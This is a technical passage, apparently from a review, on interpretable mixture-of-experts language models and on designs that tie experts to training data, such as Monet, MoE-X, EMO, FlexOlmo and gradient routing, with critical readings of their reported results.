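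The methods also differ in whether they describe the original computation. MoEfication and neuron communities keep the model's own neurons, and the components in a parameter decomposition, plus a small remainder, add up to the original matrices. Attributing an output to one of these parts therefore attributes it to something in the original model, even if the selected parts alone don't fully reproduce the output. An MxD expert, however, belongs to a newly trained layer. If the new layer's output closely matches the original layer's, that is evidence that it imitates the original well, but the original may compute that output differently.

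Researchers who divide a dense network after training can choose units that are small or that extend across layers, but they have to show, for each kind of input, that those units account for what the network did. A model trained with experts avoids this problem because its selected experts compute the layer's output.

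## Models trained so that single experts can be read

Ordinary training rewards an MoE model for predicting text well and using its experts evenly, but not for giving experts roles that people can understand. Several research groups have therefore changed the experts, the router or the training objective so that readable parts form during training. An investigator could then directly examine the parts that produced an output, without training a sparse autoencoder afterwards, which would introduce errors.

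### Multilinear experts

The simplest way to narrow each expert's role is to add more experts, but each new one normally needs its own weights. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), an earlier design by Oldfield and colleagues, avoids this by building all the experts from shared patterns. Each pattern has an input direction, an output direction and a list of how strongly each expert uses it. With R patterns, N experts that turn I numbers into O numbers need R(N + I + O) parameters instead of N × I × O. For 1,024 experts that turn 768 numbers into 1,000, using 512 patterns takes 1.4 million parameters instead of 786 million.

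Oldfield and colleagues put such a layer at the end of two pretrained image models and fine-tuned them to recognise 1,000 classes of object. They then set each expert's weights to zero in turn and recorded d, the share of its accuracy that the model lost on each class. An expert's polysemanticity is the distance

‖d − e‖

where e is 1 for the class that lost the most and 0 for every other class. An expert scores 0 if removing it destroys all the accuracy on one class and affects nothing else. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024.

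This measure combines how specific an expert is to one class with how much that class depends on it. With three classes, an expert with losses of (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 0.71. An expert with losses of (0.2, 0, 0) gets a worse score, 0.8, although it affects only one class. The falling average could therefore mean that experts became more specific, more indispensable, or both. Some of the fall is also expected simply because there are more experts. If 32 experts divide 1,000 classes between them, each has about 31, while 1,024 experts could have one each.

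The design reduced accuracy only slightly. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 256 experts per layer had a loss of 2.89, compared with 2.88 for the dense original. For language, however, the only evidence that experts specialised was a set of examples, such as an expert that was most active on compound adjectives.

### Monet

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, raised the number of experts to 262,144 in every layer of a language model. They build each expert from two halves. One list contains 512 input matrices U and the other contains 512 output matrices V. Leaving out constant terms, expert (i, j) computes

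Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx)

where σ is a nonlinear function. The two lists give 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations.

If the stream has d dimensions and each expert has m neurons, N complete experts need 2mdN parameters. Monet needs 2md√N, so quadrupling the number of experts only doubles the number of parameters. With d = 2,048, the million one-neuron experts of PEER would take about 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Building the same number of experts from two lists of 1,024 halves would take about 4.2 million.

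Sharing halves makes the experts less separate. All experts with the same input half compute the same hidden values and differ only in how they turn those values into output. Their routing weights are also linked, because each weight is the product of one score from each list. If the router gives two input halves 0.6 and 0.4 and two output halves 0.7 and 0.3, four experts run, with weights of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. The router can't run just the first and last of these in a single selection, although each layer adds up several selections. A second version of Monet, which takes half of each expert's neurons from each list, performed better.

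Park and colleagues trained Monet models with 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, along with slightly smaller dense models. Over eight benchmarks, the better version of Monet averaged 0.6 to 1.0 points below the dense models without worked examples in the prompt, and 0.7 to 1.7 points below with five. Inserting sparse autoencoders into the feed-forward layers of another model, Gemma 2 2B, lowered its average by almost ten points.

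Some experts look very specific. One responds to "Bay" in place names such as "Bay Area", and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". To test whether such experts hold separable knowledge, Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. They then deleted all the experts assigned to that subject. They did the same for programming languages in a model trained on code, and also deleted the experts whose routing scores correlated most with toxic text.

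| Experts removed | Effect on the target | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Those for one of 14 exam subjects | Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on average (0.4 to 5.5) | Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average |
| Those for one of six programming languages | Problems solved within 100 attempts fell by 9 to 31 points | Fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average |
| The 4.1% most correlated with toxic text | Probability of a toxic continuation of toxic prompts fell from 93% to 77% | Average benchmark score unchanged |

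The programming results are the strongest. The exam results are harder to interpret because the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet answers only about 35% of these four-choice questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. Engineering scores change in steps of 0.7 points, which suggests that the test has about 145 questions, so the 4.1-point drop there is only six questions.

The comparisons with other models were also uneven. For each subject, Park and colleagues removed an average of 6% of the neurons in a dense model, but only 2.2% of Monet's experts. No expert in OLMoE met their standard for a specialist, so they removed the most active one. In the Gemma model with autoencoders, scores fell by about the same amount whichever subject's features they suppressed, so most of the drop must have come from the autoencoders themselves.

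Even 2.2% of the experts is about 5,800 per layer. The removals are good evidence that Monet keeps some kinds of knowledge in removable sets of experts. They do not show that each expert in a set has one meaning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have only examples of automatic explanations for single experts and have not measured how accurate those explanations are.

### MoE-X

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept just eight experts per layer and tried to make the neurons inside them readable. They first trained small models on chess game records, because each board position has known properties to look for. For each property, they found the neuron that detected it with the highest F1 score, then averaged these scores to get a measure called coverage. Widening the feed-forward layers raised coverage, and limiting the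 number of active neurons usually did too, although the strictest limits did not work best.

An MoE layer is already wide and sparse in this sense. The neuron values of all the experts, multiplied by their routing weights, can be joined into one long list in which the unselected experts contribute only zeros. A layer that runs two of eight experts with 2,048 neurons each is therefore equivalent to a single layer of 16,384 neurons, of which at most 4,096 are active.

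MoE-X reduces the number of active neurons in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for negative inputs. In the chess models, this cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. Its router also favours the experts with the fewest predicted active neurons.

Counting those neurons would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the experts' input weights. Neuron m receives hₘ = Σ wₘᵢxᵢ and is active if hₘ is positive. Yang and colleagues assume that, for each input i, the weights of an expert's D neurons are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so every hₘ has

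mean μₕ = Σ μᵢxᵢ and variance σₕ² = Σ σᵢ²xᵢ²

The probability that such a variable is positive is Φ(μₕ/σₕ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives

expected number of active neurons ≈ D Φ(μₕ/σₕ)

The router's score for the expert is 1 − 2Φ(μₕ/σₕ), which is highest when the fewest neurons are expected to be active. As usual, the router selects the top k experts and applies a softmax to their scores.

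Suppose x = (2, 1), and both experts in a layer have weight variances of 0.16 and 0.36 for the two inputs, so that σₕ² = 0.16 × 4 + 0.36 × 1 = 1. Expert A has mean weights of −0.3 and 0.1, which give μₕ = −0.5. Expert B has mean weights of 0.1 and 0.3, which give μₕ = 0.5. About 31% of A's neurons and 69% of B's should be active. The scores are 0.38 for A and −0.38 for B, so the routing weights are 0.68 and 0.32.

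In tests on 5,000 sentences, the scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the true number of active neurons. But the scores estimate sparsity rather than relevance, so an expert with no active neurons would get the highest possible score and contribute nothing. Presumably only the prediction and load-balancing losses keep training from producing such experts. A high routing weight in MoE-X therefore means something different from a high weight in an ordinary model.

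The table compares the chess models, which have equal numbers of active parameters. Reconstruction measures how well the researchers can recover the board state from the features.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, version with the higher scores | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
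| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary MoE with the new router only | – | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Ordinary MoE with ReLU only | – | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary experts account for nearly all the improvement in coverage, and ReLU accounts for most of the further improvement in reconstruction. The new router adds only about 0.01 to each score. ReLU made the dense model's scores worse, so sparse activation alone does not explain the improvements.

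Coverage also favours models with more neurons to choose from, as did picking the best expert in the probing study by Herbst and colleagues. MoE-X has 16,384 candidates, compared with 4,096 in the dense model. In the preliminary tests, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X. Much of the benefit may therefore come from width, which an MoE provides with less computation.

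Yang and colleagues suggest that Monet and PEER did badly because their experts' scores depend on each other. Yang and colleagues' test may also be unsuited to Monet, because it examines hidden activations, while Park and colleagues identify experts by their routing scores.

For language, Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of each model on web text. At the smaller size, MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 on OpenWebText, compared with 18.4 for an ordinary MoE and 22.8 for GPT-2. Adding a sparse autoencoder to GPT-2 raised its perplexity to 31.6. At the larger size, MoE-X scored 14.8, the ordinary MoE 15.4 and GPT-2 17.2. The comparison with GPT-2 gives MoE-X an advantage, because the smaller MoE-X uses 180 million parameters per token and the smaller GPT-2 uses 124 million.

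A language model also described 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, then used the descriptions to judge whether each neuron was active in new passages. The active passages came equally from ten levels of activation strength, so the test didn't rely on the strongest examples. Descriptions of the smaller MoE-X's neurons were about as accurate as descriptions of autoencoder features from GPT-2. Descriptions of the larger MoE-X's neurons were more accurate, but the autoencoder was applied to a smaller model.

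### Geometric routing

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak tried to make the router readable as well. Their router converts each token's vector into a point with 64 coordinates and scales it to length 1. Each of the layer's 1,024 experts has a point, called a centroid, in the same space. The router selects the experts whose centroids have the highest cosine similarity to the token's point. One version selects 12 experts at once. Another selects four in each of three rounds and recalculates the token's point after every round.

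Each expert is a single neuron, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. Comparing the direction an expert writes with the vocabulary gives a list of the words that expert promotes, such as "before", "after" and "prior" for one expert, and European capitals for another. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected these lists for all 8,192 experts and judged about 15% to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic, so their description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction" is too strong.

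To test the experts' effects, they removed the expert with the highest routing weight from one layer at a time. Removing expert 420 from layer 6 for the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" caused the fall in the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9% mentioned earlier. Of these single-expert removals, it changed the predictions most, with a KL divergence of 0.468, compared with an average of 0.162 for layer 6. The model has eight layers, numbered from 0, so only layer 7 remained to compensate for the loss.

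Other tests chose experts by their labels and blocked them. Blocking an expert for time words reduced the probability of those words by 34%, and blocking one for place names reduced theirs by 23% (both relative to the original probability). Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because the router selects about 1% of a layer's experts, so a random one would seldom have run anyway. Blocking another expert that the router had selected would have been a fairer comparison.

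Rewriting the place-name expert's output vector lowered the probability of place names by 46% without changing predictions on control prompts. This is better evidence that the label describes what the expert contributes.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also pushed the router towards chosen experts, which raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. An ordinary linear router allowed steering of similar strength, so the geometry isn't necessary for control. The geometry does let researchers find experts from their centroids without first running the model on examples, but perplexity was higher, at 33.9 instead of 32.8.

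### Recording the router's history

An investigator who can read an expert may still not know why the router selected it. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) give the routers a separate state for each token, a set of 128 numbers that starts at zero and passes from layer to layer. The experts never receive this state. After each MoE layer, a small learned function adds a change, or write, to the state, and the next router uses both the state and the ordinary token vector.

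Because the state is the sum of all earlier writes, its effect on a choice between two experts splits exactly by layer. If wₐ and w_b are the weights that the router at layer L applies to the state for experts a and b, then

(wₐ − w_b) · s_L = Σ (wₐ − w_b) · Δs_ℓ, summed over earlier layers ℓ

Here s_L is the state at layer L and Δs_ℓ is the write from layer ℓ. Javat and Kazakov call the list of terms a routing ledger. Suppose a state has two numbers and three layers write (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.2, 0.8). If wₐ − w_b is (2, 1), the writes contribute 2, 0.5 and 0.4 in favour of expert a, so the first layer had the most influence through the state.

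They tested this on MoE models with 1.4 billion parameters, built from the small dense models SmolLM2 and Gemma. The state added less than 1% to the computation and barely changed perplexity. When they removed its contribution to the router scores, the selected pair of experts changed in 88% of decisions in the SmolLM2 models and 70% in the Gemma models. More than 90% of the ledger's total, ignoring signs, came from writes before the most recent one.

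Like direct logit attribution, the ledger measures only direct contributions and misses their effects on later computation. When Javat and Kazakov removed individual writes and let the rest of the model recompute, the rank correlation between the ledger and the effects on the later choice was only 0.37 in SmolLM2 but 0.82 in Gemma. A ranking that also used gradients raised these correlations to 0.77 and 0.89. Removing the ledger's top-ranked write changed the model's next-token predictions very little, with KL divergences of 0.0016 and 0.016.

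The ledger also leaves out the ordinary token vector, which carries much of the same information. A trained summary of that vector, the same size as the state at 128 numbers, predicted later routing slightly better than the state did. Javat and Kazakov found that existing methods can recover similar influences between layers in ordinary MoE models. Their design mainly provides such a record without a separate analysis, and the record doesn't show what the numbers in the state mean.

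### Assigned roles

Another approach assigns each expert a role in advance. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on classifiers that combine several kinds of data, such as a film's poster and plot summary. Each kind of data has its own expert, which handles information found only in that kind. Another expert handles information that all the kinds share, and one more handles information that appears only when they are combined. Training enforces these roles by replacing one kind of data with noise. For example, the poster expert's output should change when noise replaces the poster but not when noise replaces the plot summary.

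Kim and colleagues tested whether roles make explanations more faithful, meaning that the input features an explanation ranks highest are the ones the prediction depends on. They removed the top-ranked features and measured how far the predicted class's score fell. The comprehensiveness gap is this fall minus the fall from removing random features, so falls of 40 and 10 points give a gap of 30. They also measured a sufficiency gap by keeping only the top-ranked features. Higher values are better for both gaps.

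They suspected that experts with different roles might still learn similar internal vectors, so they added a training penalty for that similarity. These are the results for classifying screens from mobile apps:

| Training | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| No roles, no penalty | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Penalty only | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Roles and penalty | 29.1 | 16.2 |

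Assigning roles alone made the explanations less faithful, and only the combination clearly helped. Adding a penalty also raised both gaps in role-based models for predicting hospital deaths and film genres. The penalty helped a more ordinary sparse MoE without roles too, raising its comprehensiveness gap on the app screens from 20.2 to 29.0.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. With three training runs per setting, the comprehensiveness gap of 29.1 had a standard deviation of 11.4. Kim and colleagues also tried 18 strengths of the penalty and kept the one with the best explanations on validation data. They made no such selection for the model without a penalty.

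A test on artificial data shows that an expert can fit its assigned role only loosely. The researchers knew which of four experts should handle each dataset, and equal use would have given that expert 25% of the routing weight. The correct expert received only 16% to 31% without the penalty and 27% to 42% with it. An expert's designed role is therefore not enough to show that it contributed the corresponding kind of information to a particular output. The faithfulness scores concern input features, so they don't directly test attribution to experts.

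### Scale and adoption

All of these designs have had much smaller tests than the models that companies now release. The table covers the language models.

| Design | What should be readable | Largest language model tested | Cost in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilinear experts | Each expert | 124 million parameters | Loss 0.01 to 0.02 higher than a dense model's |
| Monet | Each composed expert | 4.1 billion parameters | 0.9 to 1.7 points lower on benchmarks than a dense model |
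| MoE-X | Neurons inside experts | 555 million active parameters | None on OpenWebText, compared with an ordinary MoE |
| Geometric routing | One-neuron experts and their centroids | About 84 million parameters | Perplexity about 1 higher than with a linear router |
| Persistent state | The history behind a routing choice | 1.4 billion parameters | Less than 1% more computation |

Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gpt-oss and the Qwen3 models use none of these methods. The measured drawbacks are mostly small, but a developer would have to train a large model to find out whether they stay small at that scale. Better interpretability would not by itself improve the model's scores.

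One later project builds on PEER and Monet. *Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the project's author, describes it as a bet that a model's own experts can replace autoencoder features. The experiments so far have used models with fewer than one billion parameters, trained for less than a day on one or two processors. Groups of experts have formed around subjects such as code and biomedical text. According to the post, the project has not yet shown that single experts have one meaning, or that their functions explain the model's behaviour.

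A reader of *Interpretable by Construction* raised a problem that could affect any design in which several experts run together. Training for better prediction can give a combination of experts a hidden meaning that none of them has alone. One expert alone might stand for "dog", another alone for "cat", and the two together for "bird". Each expert would look readable in most examples, but their separate meanings would give the wrong explanation whenever both ran.

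The author plans to check whether pairs of experts run together more often than expected by chance. That would not be enough to detect such a code, because words about hospitals and words about patients also occur together in ordinary text. A more direct test would be to remove one expert of a pair and check whether the other's effect on the output changes from "bird" to "cat".

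## Models trained so that sections follow the data

An investigator may understand what an expert does without knowing which training data produced it. Some developers therefore train models so that they know which data shaped each section. Even if they can't interpret a section, they could then run it alone on its own subject, replace it with an improved version, or delete it if a licence expires or its knowledge turns out to be dangerous.

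In any MoE model, an expert learns directly only from the tokens it runs on, as *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) proves formally. But ordinary training gives the developer no control over which experts learn from which text.

### EMO's document pools

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) builds on the observation that the tokens in a document usually share a subject. During training, the router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. The only extra information this requires is where each document begins and ends, so nobody has to label the subjects.

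The router first gives token t a probability pₜ(i) for each routed expert i. The pool contains the d experts with the highest average probability over the document's T tokens:

average for expert i = (1/T) Σ pₜ(i), summed over the tokens

The router then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ pₜ(j), summed over the experts j in the pool

Each token runs the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities, which also serve as the routing weights. Suppose a layer has four experts, each token runs one of them, and a three-token document has a pool of two:

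| Token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The pool is A and B. The first two tokens run A, as they would in an ordinary MoE. The third would normally run C, but C is outside the pool, so the token runs B with a weight of 0.25/(0.10 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. C therefore learns nothing directly from this document. With a pool of three, the third token could have run C.

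If every pool is the same size in training, the model works well only with that many experts. In one test, a model trained with pools of 32 scored 36.6% on the exam benchmark MMLU when it kept 32 experts, but 29.6% with eight and 33.6% with all of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore draw a random pool size for each document, from eight experts to all 127 routed ones. This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts, 33.7% with eight and 38.1% with all of them. Random sizes also make the restriction fairly loose, since only about a fifth of documents get a pool of 32 or fewer.

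Balancing the load over only a few documents would conflict with the pools of experts, so Wang, Bhagia and Min count expert use across all the processors that train the model. Training was less stable when each processor balanced the load over its own few documents.

### Keeping only some of the experts

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final stage. They also trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data.

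They then tested whether a small set of experts could handle one subject without the others. For each exam subject, they ranked the experts by their average routing probability on sample questions, kept the highest-ranked ones in each layer and deleted the rest. A single sample question, preceded by five worked examples, was enough to choose a good set.

With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard MoE lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard MoE about 15. On MMLU, EMO scored 42.8% with all its experts, 41.4% with 25% of them, and 39.9% with 12.5%. The standard model starts at 42.4%, so a loss of 15 points would leave it at about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. EMO's loss of 2.9 points is about a sixth of the full EMO model's advantage over guessing.

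These averages leave out the benchmarks' miscellaneous category, "other". In a smaller experiment, sets of 32 and eight EMO experts did worse on that category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min take this as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised. This is reasonable, because a mixture of subjects should need experts from many groups. The result also means that the small losses apply only to fairly well-defined subjects.

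Developers may be able to add much of this separation late in training. When Wang, Bhagia and Min used document pools only for the final 50 billion training tokens, about 5% of the total, the model lost 3.5 points on MMLU when run with only 25% of its experts and 6.9 points with 12.5%. These losses were larger than EMO's but smaller than the standard model's.

They also made a first attempt at replacing a section by training a set of 32 experts further on its own and putting it back into the full model. The combined model was better than the original full model but not as good as the improved set alone.

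### The full model's quality

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the full EMO model as matching the standard MoE. The scores are close, but EMO's are lower on four of the five groups of benchmarks:

| Benchmarks | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Standard MoE, 1 trillion | EMO, 130 billion tokens | Standard MoE, 130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| Five generative tasks | 57.9 | 59.7 | 49.2 | 51.0 |
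| MMLU | 42.8 | 42.4 | 38.1 | 37.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.5 | 19.3 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 12.0 | 13.9 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Each difference could be due to chance, but the standard model does better on the same four groups at both training lengths. The pools therefore probably lower performance slightly, by up to about 2 points.

### Clusters by topic and by word type

Wang, Bhagia and Min recorded the routing probabilities of the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters to see how the two models divide text. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, labeled each cluster. The standard model's clusters had labels such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles", and each document's tokens were scattered over many of them. EMO's clusters had labels such as "health, medical & wellness" and "U.S. politics & elections", and most of a document's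 tokens fell into the same cluster.

The second part of this result follows fairly directly from the training method, which made the tokens of a document share a pool of experts. The grouping of separate documents by subject is more informative, because the method did not require film reviews from two different websites, for example, to use similar experts. A comparison of 24 human-labelled domains supports this finding. In the standard model, most pairs of domains had a similarity in expert use above 0.6, while in EMO the similarity was mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers.

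EMO's routing usually settles into a pattern after the first token of a document and keeps it, so the routing record mainly reflects the document's subject. An investigator can use the record to learn which region of the model handled the text, but it is probably less useful than a standard routing record for learning what the model did at a particular word.

The pools could also help trace training data. If a developer saved the pool for every document, they could look up which experts a document could not have changed directly. With random pool sizes, that would be about 47% of the routed experts on average. Every document would still have helped train the attention layers, the embeddings and the shared expert.

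### Experts trained on separate datasets

Developers can link experts to data more directly by training each expert on its own dataset and joining the experts afterwards. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They used the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original as the four experts in each layer of an MoE model, and averaged the copies' attention layers and other remaining parameters. They then added routers and trained the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

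Averaging and joint training both break the one-to-one link between experts and datasets. The averaged attention layers contain changes from every dataset, and during joint training the router can send code to the mathematics expert, so deleting the code expert doesn't remove everything the model learned from the code. In a shorter experiment, keeping the experts fixed during joint training hardly changed the average score. Developers could use this method to keep each expert tied to its own dataset, but the shared layers would still mix the datasets.

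An expert's training data only partly predicted which text the router sent to it. The router sent competition mathematics mainly to the mathematics expert, but it sent grade-school word problems more often to the code expert and the original Llama expert. Without load balancing, the model used the mathematics expert heavily for everything and the code expert hardly at all. With load balancing, the code expert became the most used for both code and mathematics.

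Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoid the joint training. They designed FlexOlmo for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data:

1. The developers train a dense model with 7 billion parameters on public text.
2. Each data owner builds a two-expert MoE from it, with both experts starting as copies of the public model's feed-forward networks. The owner trains one expert and its router vector on private data and keeps everything else fixed.
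3. The developers collect the new experts and stack their router vectors to form the router of the joined model.

An owner's router vector starts as the average of vectors that a separate text-embedding model produces for a sample of the owner's documents. Training then adjusts it so that the expert competes sensibly with the public expert. It never competes with another owner's expert before they are joined, so Shi, Bhagia and colleagues add a negative bias bᵢ that makes each private expert harder to select:

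rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

Here rᵢ and r_pub are the router vectors of the private and public experts, and x is the token's vector. Each private expert is trained with the same fixed public expert, which helps the private experts work together later. In a test with three private datasets, training the experts without it lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

The final model has seven private experts, trained on datasets that stand in for closed ones, such as news, fiction and Reddit posts. It runs four of its eight experts on each token and averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In the smaller test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary MoE with access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same computation, and 51.5 with twice as much computation and data. Keeping datasets apart therefore leads to a lower score than pooling them if a developer is able to pool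 them and do the extra training.

### What removing an expert guarantees

In FlexOlmo's basic procedure, a private dataset changes only its owner's expert and router vector. Deleting both leaves exactly the model that would exist if the owner had never taken part. Training-data attribution usually has to approximate the comparison between models trained with and without a dataset, because retraining takes so much compute. With FlexOlmo, for example, a user can run the same prompt with and without an expert trained on news to see how the news data affected the answer.

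Removing a private expert, which has about 4.3 billion parameters, can show the effect of its whole dataset but not which article mattered. The effect on FlexOlmo could also differ from the effect of the same articles on a model trained on everything together.

An optional final step trains all the router vectors on public documents that a classifier picked for their resemblance to the private datasets. This raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4. The tuning itself uses no private text, but it slightly weakens the guarantee because, if an owner later withdraws, the remaining router vectors still reflect documents chosen to resemble that owner's data.

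Removing a dataset also doesn't necessarily remove the ability it helped teach. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues deleted the news expert, scores for writing news fell and other scores barely changed. But the public model, which had no news dataset, already scored 76.0 on that task, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. A model can learn to write news, and perhaps many of the same facts, from other text.

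While an expert is in use, people may be able to extract some of its training text. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and sampled ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for a dense model trained on the dataset, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on the dataset. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the parameters.

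### Gradient routing

FlexOlmo requires the datasets to be separate before training. Gradient routing trains one model on mixed data and controls which parameters each example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. A mask blocks or weakens gradients as they pass back through the network. In the simplest form, an example z changes parameter θⱼ by

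−η mⱼ(z) × ∂L(z)/∂θⱼ

Here η is the step size, L is the loss, and the mask mⱼ(z) is 1 if the example may change the parameter and 0 if it may not. To isolate virology, a developer could reserve some neurons, let virology text change only those neurons, and delete them after training. Unlike the router in an MoE, the mask acts only during training and doesn't decide which parameters run.

Cloud and colleagues tested a version of this on a language model with 700 million parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and directed the updates from those tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially damaged the whole model, so they repaired it by training it briefly on ordinary text. They then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the model on two biology documents.

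| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology related to weapons | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same, without the 20 chosen tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary educational web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The final column shows partial removal. A rise of 0.182 lowers the probability of the correct token by about 17%, compared with 3% on ordinary text. The second row shows that the effect went well beyond the 20 chosen tokens.

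Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". Suppose a model has to produce the value 10 on virology text, and its output is the sum of an ordinary parameter w and a reserved parameter v. If labelled text has already raised v to 8 and w is still 0, the error on unlabelled virology text is 2. Training splits this error equally between the two parameters and ends with w = 1 and v = 9, so deleting v removes most of the ability. If the developer had filtered out the labelled text and trained w alone on the unlabelled text, w would have reached 10.

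Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. After they deleted these, the model predicted biology articles less well than models trained without those articles, probably because other articles also contain biology. The model needed 350 steps of training on biology to regain the lost performance, as many as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. A model whose biology knowledge was removed after training by a conventional method needed only 50. Gradient masking slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5–6%.

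*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a related design called GRAM in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds small modules beside the main feed-forward network, one for each sensitive subject. Labels on the data, instead of a learned router, determine which module runs and learns. An operator can later switch modules on or off for different users. One training run with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, provides 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

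In an 800-million-parameter model, switching off a subject's module had about the same effect as training without that subject's labelled data. As the models grew, those without a subject fell further behind ordinary models on that subject, though Roland and colleagues trained the two largest sizes only once. They have not tested how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, affects the separation. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing after pretraining, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They confined unwanted behaviour to added neurons, which they could then remove (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*).

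### Leakage and missing labels

The designs differ in how much a dataset can change outside its own section:

| Design | What assigns data to a section | Other parameters the data can change |
|---|---|---|
| EMO | The router's pool for each document | Attention layers, embeddings and the shared expert |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Separate training, then the router | Any, during joint training |
| FlexOlmo | Separate training by the data owner | None in the basic procedure |
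| Gradient masking on Wikipedia | Labels | Any, if the text has no label |
| GRAM | Labels | All the shared parameters, on some batches |

GRAM allows this leakage deliberately. In the 800-million-parameter model, text on a sensitive subject updated the shared parameters in half of its batches, because this improved performance on the subject. Switching off the virology module therefore doesn't remove all the effects of the virology text, even if every label is correct. The evidence that it removes the ability comes from measured performance, including attempts to restore the ability with about 500,000 tokens of further training. Someone with much more data could probably recover more of it.

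Shilov, Cloud and colleagues measured leakage from missing labels in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They wanted to remove Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as this equivalent number of tokens divided by the number left unlabelled, which is 0.7% here. Filtering would have a leakage of 100%, because the model would learn normally from every token the filter missed.

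Leakage was lower in larger models, but the models tested ranged only from 8 million parameters up to the size of this one. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate, since many of its tokens never occur in the English stories. Biology and medicine share far more vocabulary and knowledge, so these figures may be too optimistic about separating those two fields.

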